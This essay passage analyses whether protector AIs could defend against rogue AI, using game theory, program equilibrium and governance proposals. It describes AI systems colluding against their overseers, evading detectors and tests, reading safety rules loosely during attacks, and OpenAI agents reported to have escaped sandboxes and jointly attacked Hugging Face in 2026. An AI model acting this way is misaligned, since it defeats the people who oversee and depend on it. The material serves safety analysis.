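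In Goldstein's numerical example, two enemies each get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Let *x* be the chance that the enemy fights without limits. Holding back is worth 0.4(1 − *x*), and fighting without limits is worth 0.1*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*), so holding back is better only if *x* is below one half. Each side therefore has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other probably will too, and a focal point gives it a reason to think so.

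People and AI systems would lack many of the usual focal points for bargaining. An AI may have no cities, and civilian and military AI systems may not be clearly distinct, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return for their own safety. Many data centres are inside human cities, so attacking them could kill large numbers of people.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better and capping how fast they grow. He also proposes giving AI systems territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and publishing a "price list" that pairs each human city with a computer cluster. The list would do little to deter an AI that could copy itself elsewhere before losing the cluster, and an AI might not want land in Antarctica.

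### When both sides are AI systems

Rival AI forces serving human governments would have more focal points than the opponents Goldstein describes. Both sides have cities, hospitals and borders, and the governments could agree to leave each other's hospitals and nuclear command systems alone. Limits are harder to set inside computer networks, where an intruder only gathering information may look the same as one preparing an attack.

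Two AI systems might also find it easier to agree about who would win. Goldstein fears that people and machines would draw different conclusions from the same evidence, but two models with similar training might reason similarly. Each would still have secret information that the other lacked, and shared mistakes could lead both to underestimate the damage from a war.

Shifts in power become harder to predict because both sides are improving. If both double their strength every few months, neither has to fall behind. But if they improve in jumps at different times, the lead may switch repeatedly, and the side that is ahead may have reason to attack before the other's next model is ready. Goldstein's cap on growth would help only if it applied to both sides.

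A deal also depends on the two sides' relative strength. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that deals between people or countries work only if neither side can defeat the other with high enough certainty. He doubts that this would hold between humanity and a superintelligence. The same condition applies to a deal between a superpower's AI force and a small country's protective AI.

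This is compatible with Fearon's argument that a bargaining range exists even if one side is sure to win. If A has a 99% chance of winning and a war would do it damage worth only 1% of the prize, it will leave B at most 2%. That bargain is worth almost nothing to B, and A can demand the rest whenever it likes. A weak protector could therefore improve its owners' terms mainly by increasing the damage an attacker would suffer, even if it had no hope of winning.

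### Rivals that watch each other

Some people hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep each other in check. Brin (2023), a physicist and science-fiction writer, says in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* that experts tend to imagine future AI systems as the slaves of corporations, as an ever-expanding blob, or as a single machine that rules everything. Brin thinks all three lead to disaster.

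His alternative, set out in Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul*, is to encourage AI systems to become separate individuals that compete with each other. He argues that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is making them hold each other accountable, as opposing lawyers do in court. Soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, he says, so people should reward them for reporting each other, perhaps with extra memory or processing power. This system might keep working even after AI systems become too clever for humans to regulate.

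An AI has to be identifiable before anybody can hold it responsible. Brin therefore wants every advanced AI that seeks trust to keep a "soul kernel" in a specific piece of hardware. Most of the AI could run elsewhere, but others could check the kernel to verify its identity, and refuse to do business with an AI that didn't have one. This practice could spread faster than laws can, because no parliament has to approve it.

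Brin's proposal suits AI systems that want customers better than it suits rival AI forces, because an army doesn't need its enemy's business. Opposing lawyers can also rely on a court that is stronger than either of them, and Brin declines to design one for AI systems. His rewards could also undermine the equality that the plan needs, since the AI that reported the most offences would receive the most computing power. He says he doesn't know whether the plan would work, but he thinks nothing else can.

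### Copying the opponent's strategy

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a more precise reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use an analogous one to gain about as much. Christiano means flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which its owners can later use for whatever they want.

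If the assumption is true, a group with well-behaved AI systems and 90% of the world's resources can expect to keep roughly 90% of the influence. The group needs only a protector that performs as well as its opponent, not LeCun's specialist that wins every time.

The idea resembles a result about fair contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players have the same moves, neither can have a strategy that reliably beats the other, because the opponent could use it too.

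Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on his post, sorts them into groups. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals whose achievement is easy to check. An AI told to acquire computers can count them, but one told to keep a population safe and free has no such measure. Groups also unite more easily around simple goals.

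People have other handicaps. They may have to stay alive to work out what they want to do with their influence, while a machine with a fixed goal can pursue it even if no one survives. The attacker can therefore release a pathogen that harms only the other side, and the protector can't do the same. Opponents can also persuade people, which favors whoever has the goals that are easiest to argue for.

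Threats are another exception, because carrying one out can leave everybody worse off. An AI that cares about nothing in a city can threaten to destroy it unless the protector hands over some computers. If the protector makes the same threat, it endangers the people it guards. The commenter points out that the argument behind the assumption holds only for contests in which no value is lost overall, so it fails when one side can threaten to destroy value. A participant in a later exchange, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, thinks such exceptions would be few if people had almost completely solved alignment and cared mostly about resources in the distant future.

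The computer scientist Wei Dai objected in the comments that people might not understand an opponent's subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that respected its users' mistakes would then do worse than one that ignored them. Christiano answered that users could tell their AI to acquire flexible influence for them and leave them in control. This is reasonable, but users would then have to trust a strategy they cannot judge. Christiano also conceded in the comments that people might simply hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

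Most of these exceptions put the protector at a disadvantage, because it has people to look after and its opponent may not. They matter less between two states, whose AI forces both have populations to protect.

### When attackers have the advantage

A balance among many powers lasts only while attackers are at a disadvantage. If a single surprise attack can destroy a rival and its means of retaliation, the balance ends as soon as someone discovers such an attack and is willing to use it. Each additional power makes such an attack more likely, even if no single power is likely to launch one.

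When there are more powers, there are also more that might notice one power's preparations. If each of the nine others has an independent 20% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. The others then have to believe the warning and act together in time. This works best against large preparations that involve many people, any of whom might talk.

A superintelligence could remove much of that protection. It would need few human helpers and might build weapons underground or in space, where its rivals couldn't watch. It would also be hard to punish if it hid copies of itself beyond their reach. A balance between AI forces of roughly human ability could therefore last for years and then fail when one became much more capable, unless all the powers agreed not to take that step and could check each other's compliance.

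### Bargaining by reading code

Machines may have one advantage over states in making such agreements. One program can read another's code, whereas a government cannot read a foreign leader's mind to check whether a promise is sincere.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In its games, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses a move.

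Take the prisoner's dilemma about racing to superintelligence, in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Now suppose each state submits this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

The programs match, both states hold back, and each gets 3. If one state secretly submits a different program, the programs don't match and the other state races. The state that cheated then gets 2 at best, so neither state gains by changing its program. Because the punishment for cheating is written into the programs, the states solve the commitment problem without a court or a second round.

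Tennenholtz proved that programs can make many unequal bargains stable, as well as equal ones. Some set of programs will support any result that the players' strategies can produce, provided it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure while the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the race, each state can secure 2 for itself. One stable bargain therefore has state A always holding back while B races one time in three, which gives A an average of 2 and B about 3.3. Reading each other's code lets the two sides trust a bargain, but they can still disagree over which one to choose. They could also use it to make bargains at the expense of the people they guard.

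The exact comparison is fragile, because a single extra space in one file would set off the race. *Robust program equilibrium* proposes a program that usually copies what the other program would do against it, but with some small probability cooperates without checking. Suppose that probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. After 20 levels on average, one of the simulated programs cooperates without checking. Every program above it copies that choice, so both real programs cooperate. Against an opponent that always races, the program mistakenly holds back only 5% of the time.

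*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* finds that programs which simulate each other cannot reach all the bargains in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead use programs that cooperate after proving mathematical statements about each other's code. These programs don't have to be identical, and an opponent cannot exploit them.

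### Why a neural network is harder to check

All these results are about programs whose behaviour others can work out from the code. But as Bengio explains, engineers design only how a large neural network learns, and what it learns is so complex and opaque that hidden intentions are hard to detect or rule out. An inspector with the complete file would see a very long list of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from such a list that the network will never attack.

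Tennenholtz's exact comparison would still be possible, because a computer can easily check whether two files are identical. But the owners could change the network's instructions, and the inspectors would need proof that the file they saw was the one running on the other side's computers.

An inspector could run a copy of the other side's network through thousands of simulated crises, but the network might detect the tests and behave better than usual. It might also give different answers to the same question, as the models did in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Rivals are unlikely to hand over a copy in any case, since whoever has it can search it for weaknesses or use it as a weapon.

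Rivals could try to verify something simpler than the network. For example, each could put a short program between its AI and its weapons that allowed interception but blocked any attack on foreign computers. Inspectors could read that program line by line and perhaps prove that it worked. They would then have to make sure the AI couldn't get around it. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a shared service, so inspectors would have to examine every other connection as carefully as the program itself.

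## Whether the protector stays loyal, and to whom

If inspectors confirm that a protector cannot attack foreign computers, that reassures neighbouring countries. It reassures the owners less, because the protector needs access to their computers to defend them. A strong protector could still ruin its owners if it went wrong on its own, sided with the AI systems it is supposed to stop, or obeyed a commander who turned it against them.

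### A defender with faults of its own

Bengio took Russell's remark about the NRA to mean that defensive robots can be misaligned like any other robots, but would also be armed. A misaligned coffee robot would first have to find a way to hurt people, whereas a protector's owners give it one, along with access to their networks and permission to shut down machines before anyone can object.

Whether this risk is worth taking depends on the threat from hostile AIs. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a hostile AI causes a catastrophe, and a protector would prevent 60% of such catastrophes. The protector then removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, so it makes people safer only if its own yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 1.2%. If the threat from hostile AIs later falls to 0.2%, that limit falls to about 0.12%. A protector that used to make people safer may then exceed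 the limit, so somebody has to be able to switch it off.

Nobody can measure these chances. In 2019, Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can fix misalignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If each version of a protector has a 99.9% chance of being safe, and its owners replace it three times a year, the chance of at least one unsafe version over 20 years is about 6%.

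The faults may also appear during an attack, when the protector is needed most. Bengio explains that developers cannot list everything an AI must not do, so they give it a main goal and an approximate set of safety rules, presumably in ordinary language. This works well as long as the AI can easily reach the goal within the rules. When it can't, it tends to find a reading of the rules that respects their letter and lets it succeed, much as a company's lawyers do. A protector's job is harder during an attack than in peacetime, so years of good behaviour in peacetime are little guide to how it will treat its rules in a battle. Under a rule against disrupting hospitals, for example, it might decide that a hospital's network is no longer covered because an attacker is using it.

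Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, agrees that AI could help people defend themselves against rogue AI, but says they would probably need safe and aligned AI first. He also describes two less dangerous kinds of AI. Specialised systems have no broad understanding of people and society, so they make mistakes but are unlikely to escape control. The other kind is superhuman AI that only answers questions and has no goals of its own, which he is quite confident people could build.

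Both kinds suit LeCun's idea of a narrow protector, but each gives up something a protector may need. A specialist may be unable to respond if its opponent switches to another kind of attack. An AI that only answers questions could find flaws in software or design a vaccine, but people would have to carry out its advice, which takes time. Bengio warns that it would not be difficult to write a program that asks such a system how to reach a goal and then acts on the answers. Auto-GPT turned ChatGPT into an agent in this way. A government losing a fast-moving battle would be tempted to do the same with its adviser.

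### Whether the owners can correct it

LeCun answered in 2019 that people have been correcting misaligned values for thousands of years, by teaching children how to behave and by passing laws that give adults and companies a reason to behave well. He thought machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He also wanted part of a machine's objective to be trainable, so that its handlers could teach it through simple interaction, without reprogramming it. He admitted that people sometimes fail to correct corporations and governments, and called this a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI.

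LeCun thought he and Russell disagreed mainly about the risk of building a powerful machine with a bad objective that nobody could change. That risk is larger for a protector than for most machines. If its owners can easily rewrite its objective, an attacker who steals their credentials can rewrite it too, and gains a weapon already inside their defences. The owners will therefore want to make the objective hard to change. The better they do this, the closer they come to the machine LeCun thought nobody would be foolish enough to build. They could require several people to approve each change, but this would also slow urgent corrections. Bengio replied to LeCun that misalignment does more harm as machines become more powerful, and leaves people less time to react.

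LeCun also suggested that other AI systems could set the protector's objective. Bengio objected that AI critics are biased. His examples were image discriminators and actor-critic learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. Because the critic is biased, engineers use its estimate only as a baseline, an expected result to compare with the actual one, and not as the objective. Using the baseline makes learning less noisy.

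A small bias in the critic can do great harm when a capable system searches for the plan the critic scores highest. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful but gets the critic's top score. If the protector carries out the first plan it generates, the chance of harm is 0.1%. If it generates a thousand plans and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance is about 63%, so the same critic becomes less reliable as the protector improves. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes a similar problem with tools that detect bad intentions. Training an AI until the detector finds nothing partly improves its intentions and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

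Engineers could keep retraining the critic as the protector changes. Bengio treated the problem as a research challenge and liked Russell's approach, in which the machine remains uncertain about what people want and avoids actions that might hurt them. This would make a protector much less likely to wipe a hospital's computers by mistake, but it would also give attackers a good reason to hide there.

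### Whether the machines would collude

People who don't trust one AI can use another to monitor it. The danger is collusion, in which the AI systems cooperate against the interests of the people who deployed them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Muehlhauser once ran, thinks sufficiently advanced systems would do that. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs for safety and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, without knowing what the checker wants. The checker can accept if it can verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, somewhat like the programs in Tennenholtz's games. Humans cannot do this reasoning, so they cannot join the deal. Yudkowsky concludes that 20 superintelligences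 with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

He also gives a version without the decision theory. The designer hides in its design a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker, being superhuman, can see this, but a human cannot.

Two AI systems can have reason to collude even if neither cares about the other. Suppose each values its own victory at 1, and both the other's victory and continued human control at 0. If they collude and toss a coin to decide which of them controls the universe, the deal is worth 0.5 to each on average. They have nothing to gain only if their goals are exactly opposed, so that each values the other's victory at −1 and the coin toss is worth 0. If each values the other's victory at −0.8, the toss is still worth 0.1. People could try to build pairs of AI systems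 with exactly opposite goals, but Yudkowsky, in a later exchange with Drexler, replied that this would require far more control over an AI's goals than present methods allow.

People could also offer an AI a better deal than the conspirators do, for instance the extra computing power that Brin wants to give to AI systems that report others. If 20 systems plan to share the universe equally and have a 20% chance of success, each system's expected share is only 1%, and a smaller but certain reward might be more attractive. But to claim the reward, the AI would have to reveal that it was in a position to betray people, and it might expect them to retrain it instead.

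Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates his older argument that people can readily prevent AI systems from colluding. He thinks collusion is harder the more the systems differ in their abilities, knowledge, circumstances and roles, and that adding more systems can make it harder still. In his arrangement, several different AI systems propose answers and others look for faults in them. Each system has only the information its task requires and communicates through a few limited channels. It starts every problem afresh, so it cannot form a relationship with the others. Drexler claims only that people can find arrangements in which AI systems don't collude, and that it would be a mistake to reject these because of a general belief that clever machines always cooperate.

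His argument assumes that one objector can stop a plot. Suppose each of 20 critics has a 90% chance of joining in. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is about 12%. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 90%. But if the plot needs only a few members, adding critics helps the plotters, which is one reason dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small. If each critic independently has a 30% chance of joining, the chance that at least three join is under 3% in a group of three and about 96% in a group of 20.

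A rule that lets any critic stop a plan also blocks some good plans. If each of the 20 critics independently objects to 1% of good plans, together they block about 18% of them. This may be acceptable when people are designing a defence over several months, but it could be disastrous during an attack.

A protector on duty also breaks most of Drexler's other conditions. It has to remember what happened a minute ago, exchange information with other defensive systems and understand the wider situation. It meets the same opponents repeatedly and sees what they do. His arrangement is therefore much better suited to designing defences than to operating them. Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what use they would be against stronger ones six months later. Drexler then proposed using AI systems to plan and build strong defences before more dangerous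 AI arrives.

Yudkowsky had another objection, which is a particular problem for protectors. He would feel safer, though still not safe, with an AI that thought about a single engineering problem and set off an alarm if it started thinking about minds. AI systems that spy on each other have to think about minds and deception all the time, and so does a protector, because it has to work out what a deceitful opponent will do next.

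There is evidence that machines far short of superintelligence can collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had instructed them to and they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, then both gradually raised their prices again. They competed repeatedly and could see each other's prices, conditions that Drexler expects to encourage collusion. Neither program read the other's code, so Yudkowsky's condition isn't necessary for this simple kind of cooperation. However, the programs were pursuing the profit their designers had asked for, at customers' expense.

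The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to what a protector's owners should fear, since OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart and they cooperated anyway. It also fits Drexler's account fairly well, because most of the agents ran on the same model, they had found a way to communicate, and the attack could go ahead without the agents that refused to join. The incident does not settle what happens when a protector faces a hostile AI, because these agents had similar tasks and none had the job of stopping the others.

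### A loyal machine and a disloyal commander

Even a protector that is aligned and never colludes obeys someone. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, groups the catastrophic risks of AI into destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. A protector may reduce the risks of chaos and rogue AI while concentrating power further.

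People who want to seize power have always needed others to help them, and the others sometimes refuse. In August 1991, a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If a coup needs 50 officers, each with an independent 95% chance of obeying, all 50 will obey only about 8% of the time. If AI systems replace 45 of them, the remaining five will all obey about 77% of the time.

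Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to themselves. They also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into an AI that other people will use, and that only a few people may have access to the most powerful systems. A protector programme could face all three risks. The protector takes orders from its commander, an engineer could hide a loyalty in it that goes unnoticed until it affects a critical decision, and the need for secrecy gives those in charge a good excuse to deny everyone else access.

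The forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* argues that the hacking ability of models like Claude Mythos Preview reduces the number of people a coup needs. A small group might not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt the right digital systems at the right moment. Giving defenders early access delays the spread of such abilities, but it also temporarily gives a few organisations a power nobody else can match.

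Owners could build a protector that refuses unlawful orders. Some of the agents in July 2026 refused to attack Hugging Face because they thought it was wrong, so AI systems can sometimes behave this way. But a president planning a coup would probably tell the protector that enemy agents controlled the parliament, and it would have to decide whether to believe him. If it refused orders too readily, an enemy could paralyse it by making lawful orders look unlawful. A protector that overrules its commander for good reasons may also be hard to tell from one that is misaligned.

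### Who decides what is rogue

The commander can decide which machines to call rogue. If an AI has escaped, its owner will usually want it stopped and may let the protector in. But some owners might want their AI to take over because they believe it would run the world better than people do, and others might not believe it is dangerous. A commander could also call a rival AI force rogue when it is obeying its own government, or use the word for an opposition party's computers.

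A test that everybody knew in advance would make this harder. It could check whether the owner can still switch the AI off, and whether the AI has copied itself onto other people's machines without permission. An AI helping its owner to seize power might pass both parts, so the test would also have to cover what the AI was doing. Broadening the test in this way would leave more to the commander's judgement.

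Once somebody has made that decision, the law still limits what a protector may do. Barten and Martin expected a law-abiding protector to be at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage depends on who owns the protector. A security company may defend its clients' computers, but in many countries it would commit a crime by breaking into somebody else's, even to stop an attack coming from them. Police have wider powers, but generally only inside their own country and after somebody has broken a law. An AI that gained power entirely by lawful persuasion might never give the police grounds to act.

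Armed forces can act abroad, but the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Lawyers disagree about when a cyber operation counts as force or as an armed attack. The disagreement matters most when a rogue AI is running on computers in a country whose government has done nothing wrong. A secret service could operate there without permission, but if that government found out, it might interpret the operation as an attack.

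A parliament could pass laws that give its protector greater powers. Those laws would also apply to its own citizens' computers, and the next government would inherit the laws.

### People without a protector

Most countries could not afford to build their own protector, or at least not one as good as the best. Some kinds of protection would reach them anyway. A company that repairs widely used software protects every user who installs the patch, and a vaccine protects people wherever a government is willing to send it. But in active defence, whoever commands the system decides whom to save first when two places are attacked at once. Attackers may also turn to undefended countries when defended ones become too difficult to attack.

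The owners of protectors have a selfish reason to care about this, since a rogue AI could gather strength on badly defended computers abroad. Bengio thinks that safety will eventually require every country to join a treaty, and that poorer countries will sign only if the others agree to share AI's benefits and not use it to dominate them. A country that depends on another's protector is in a weak position to insist on either condition, because the owner could threaten to withdraw the protector or make demands about trade or military bases in return for it.

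### Company, state or coalition

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio compared the groups that might build defensive AI. A company could probably raise money fastest, but its investors would expect it to gain market share. That would give it a reason to keep discoveries from other defenders and to take risks with safety. For example, an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses.

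A government doesn't need to make a profit, and it can give a protector more legal authority than a company can. But it might use the protector for military or economic dominance over other countries, or against its political opponents at home. A government that is trustworthy now may not stay that way. Bengio writes that if one democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then stopped being a democracy, humanity as a whole could be in danger.

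Bengio therefore proposed a network of independent, nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money but not control the laboratories. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computers. The rules would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance. His summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, stresses the need to avoid a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of power.

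Under Bengio's plan, the laboratories would share their discoveries with each other. If one of them produced a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, that AI would face several good ones at least as capable. If one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would have comparable AI to counterbalance it.

Bengio has since acknowledged that equal ability may not be enough for a protective AI to stop a rogue one. In his reply to people who expect good AI systems to win because good people outnumber bad ones, he points out that a rogue AI could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker, such as a biological weapon. Human armies are restrained by the fear of infecting their own side, but a rogue AI would not be.

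Because of this sharing, a rogue AI from one laboratory might know how all the others planned to stop it. If the laboratories copied each other's best methods, their AI systems would also become more alike, so they might share the same faults and collude more easily. Bengio expects the laboratories to pursue different approaches independently, which would help if they kept doing so after one approach began to look best.

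Bengio also wants the network to keep its defensive methods secret, because a rogue AI could read published methods and design attacks to get around them. Secrecy becomes harder with more members. If each of ten laboratories has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Voters also cannot easily judge whether a secret programme is obeying its rules, so the network would need outside inspectors whom both the public and the laboratories trust.

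The plan would also look different to countries outside the coalition, such as China, which would see a group of rival democracies secretly building the most capable AI they could while promising not to use it for dominance. Bengio wants the umbrella organisation to work with a body that represents all countries, and to share some safety methods with everyone. Elsewhere, he prefers to leave the most powerful AI to neutral international organisations, which he compares to a combination of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such an organisation would cause less alarm because fewer countries would be outside it, and it would also bring rivals under the same command.

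### Whether a coalition could act in time

Bengio's laboratories would work closely with their members' national security agencies to deploy the defences the laboratories develop. He does not say who would give the order in an emergency. He concedes that dictators might act faster than democracies, but expects them to decide badly because they are too sure of their own interpretation of events. He compares dictators to a machine-learning method that considers only the explanation that best fits the data, and democratic decision-making to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs every plausible explanation.

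Suppose an alarm has a 60% chance of being a real attack and a 40% chance of being a fault. Striking back at an innocent country would do 100 units of harm, and waiting during a real attack would lead to 30. A dictator who acts on the most likely explanation strikes back, with an average harm of 40, while a government that weighs both possibilities waits, with an average harm of 18. This shows why it matters to weigh both possibilities, but not that democracies do so. Democracies have also gone to war on bad evidence, and several of them acting together need time to agree.

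The voting rule determines how much time they need. Suppose five governments share command of a protector. Each independently has an 80% chance of approving a necessary action within an hour and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one.

| Who must approve | Chance of approving a necessary action within an hour | Chance of approving an abusive action |
|---|---|---|
| One government that commands alone | 80% | 10% |
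| Any one of the five | over 99.9% | 41% |
| Any three of the five | 94% | 1% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

With these numbers, a majority vote among five governments does better than a single government at both jobs, but a rule requiring unanimity would fail in most emergencies. Allies that share intelligence reports, or ask the same AI for advice, will often be wrong together, so the real advantage of a majority vote would be smaller.

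An alliance can reach a decision within a day. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO took about 24 hours to invoke its mutual defence clause for the first time, on the condition that the attacks had come from abroad, which it confirmed about three weeks later. A day would have been soon enough in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three days after setting up their new message board, but too late against GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run through AISI's hardest network took little more than five hours. Having a single commander doesn't guarantee speed. OpenAI had sole control of its agents, and it still took more than three weeks after the alert on 27 June to discover what they had done.

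A committee can't vote on each move in a fight between machines, so the members would have to agree on standing orders beforehand. The protector could immediately block intruders and disconnect its members' computers. It would need a majority vote to act on anyone else's computers, and that permission would lapse after a few hours unless the members renewed it. NATO's fighter aircraft already work under rules of this kind, taking off to intercept unknown planes without waiting for the member governments to meet.

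Standing orders work less well if the rogue AI comes from one of the coalition's own laboratories. The laboratory's home country would have a vote on whether to attack the laboratory's computers, and might insist that the AI was still under control. The other four members could exclude that country from the vote, but then any four members could take command of the protector by accusing the fifth of losing control of an AI.
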